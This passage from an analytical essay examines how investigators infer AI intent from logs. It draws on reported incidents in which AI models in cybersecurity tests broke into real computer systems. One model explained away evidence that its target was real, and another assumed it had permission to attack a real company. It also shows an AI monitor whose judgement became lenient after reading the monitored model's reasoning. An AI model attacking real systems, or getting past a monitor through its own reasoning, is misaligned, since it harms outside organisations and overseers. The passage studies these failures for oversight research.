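An effect would be fairly easy to measure. Engineers who had not used the model could take the software as it was before the repairs and fix it themselves. They could then run both repaired versions on the same model and examine every task where the results differed. Broken tests often fail models that did the work correctly, so a change in the score would not be suspicious in itself. If the model benefited from being released, a higher score would be worrying on a test of reliability, and a lower score would be worrying on a test of the ability to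 help with a cyberattack.

Wildeford credited Anthropic for publishing so much detail, but argued that independent evaluators with real authority were still needed. Because of the disclosure, outsiders at least know which results to check first. A developer that used its model the same way without disclosing it would appear safer.

### Inferring intent from a log

A model's written reasoning can be misleading evidence of what it was trying to do, even though it seems similar to the explanatory memo that investigators look for when they suspect a company. Anthropic found this in 2026, after several of its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The test designers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

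Anthropic's first report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that judgement in a longer assessment, saying it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they had written.

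The investigators used four kinds of evidence, each with weaknesses. They read each model's reasoning, which may leave things out. They stopped the record at various points to ask the model questions, but its answers changed with the wording. They reran the record with altered evidence, but an altered rerun may not behave like the original. They also examined the model's internal activity, using tools that can produce wrong explanations.

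The investigators combined these methods to study a model called Claude Mythos 5. During the incident, the model clearly treated the evidence it saw as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece, judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model could recognise the evidence but had explained it away while pursuing its task.

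The reruns tested whether this affected the model's actions. At one point in the record, stronger signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which the model wrote that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. It abandoned that route only when told outright that the target was on the public internet. Anthropic calls this recklessness, a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

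Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference when the investigators reran the scenario. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns in which the model interacted with the target from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit ban reduced it to zero. The two models did similar damage for different reasons, and the investigators could not have established those reasons from the actions alone. The reruns work much like Ward and colleagues' behavioural test of intent.

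Concealment would have left other traces, such as deleted records or attempts by the model to disguise its actions. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence or evade oversight. This conclusion is fairly strong for the model's actions, which the logs recorded, but weaker for what it may have kept to itself. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when the investigators described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. In 19% of cases where the model called its surroundings simulated, its internal activity also contained some sign that they were real. Anthropic treats both findings as only suggestive.

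Anthropic ran an automated monitor, itself an AI model, over the record of the Mythos 5 incident to see whether it would have raised an alarm. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions. When the investigators removed the monitored model's reasoning and left everything else, it flagged about half. The reasoning had led the monitor to judge the activity harmless.

This comes close to the ideal comparison of the same work with and without the system's explanation. The monitor had a standard to apply, since its job was to catch seriously reckless behaviour and the attacks had reached real systems. The reasoning made its judgement more lenient. But this is one record and one monitor, which was not supervising the model at the time. There is also no evidence that Mythos 5 wrote its reasoning to mislead a monitor. It seems to have misled itself in the same way, or at least to have written as if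 it had. The finding therefore meets most of the test for a single case, but it does not show intent or repetition.

### Who can see the records

Much of this evidence is stronger than what investigators of human agencies can usually get. Heims and Moxon, for example, could not rerun a Vioxx meeting and leave out the adviser Merck had paid.

| | Public agency | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| What the suspected influencer did | Letters, comments and minutes, with few records of private conversations | Logs of the model's outputs and actions, often with its written reasoning |
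| What would have happened otherwise | Nobody can repeat the decision | Staff can rerun the model from a chosen moment with altered evidence |
| Past decision-makers | They leave, forget or die | Staff can save copies of models, including automated judges |
| Who can look | Courts, legislators, inspectors and people who use freedom of information laws | Mainly the developer and the outsiders it admits |

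The last row is the main weakness, because freedom of information laws generally apply to public bodies, not private companies. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) examines how outsiders might detect AI systems operating beyond human control. It concludes that public sources can reveal some warning signs, but that many of the most useful records, such as internal logs, belong to the companies. It also warns that outsiders will see less as more systems run on their users' own machines.

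Companies sometimes give outside investigators access. Anthropic published the full record of the Mythos 5 incident and signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. This access is generous by the standards of most corporate investigations, but the company under investigation granted it and negotiated the terms.

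An outside body that runs its own tests doesn't depend as much on this kind of permission. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. But Hackenburg and colleagues, several of whom work at the institute, released their data and only 24 sample conversations, because an institute policy forbids sharing transcripts. The conversations often contain personal details, and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. Both are good reasons, but other researchers can't check most of what the AI wrote.

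Even an investigator with complete access would struggle to read every record. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for similar incidents. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. An earlier search, which also relied on AI agents, had missed the set of records containing the fourth incident. That may have been an ordinary mistake, but an AI reviewer can also be persuaded by the reasoning in the records, as the monitor was. It would be sensible to have people read a random sample and to rerun the AI reviewer with the reasoning removed.

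The logs also mostly describe the model, but a claim of capture is about its overseers. Bollinger and colleagues report that people review an AI agent's work less critically as it proves useful, and gradually hand it decisions they never meant to give up. They argue that investigators need to watch how people respond to the agent to detect this. That requires dated records of what each reviewer saw, how long they spent on it and what they decided. A developer can rerun an old model, but without these records it can't find out how carefully reviewers were reading the model's work at the time.
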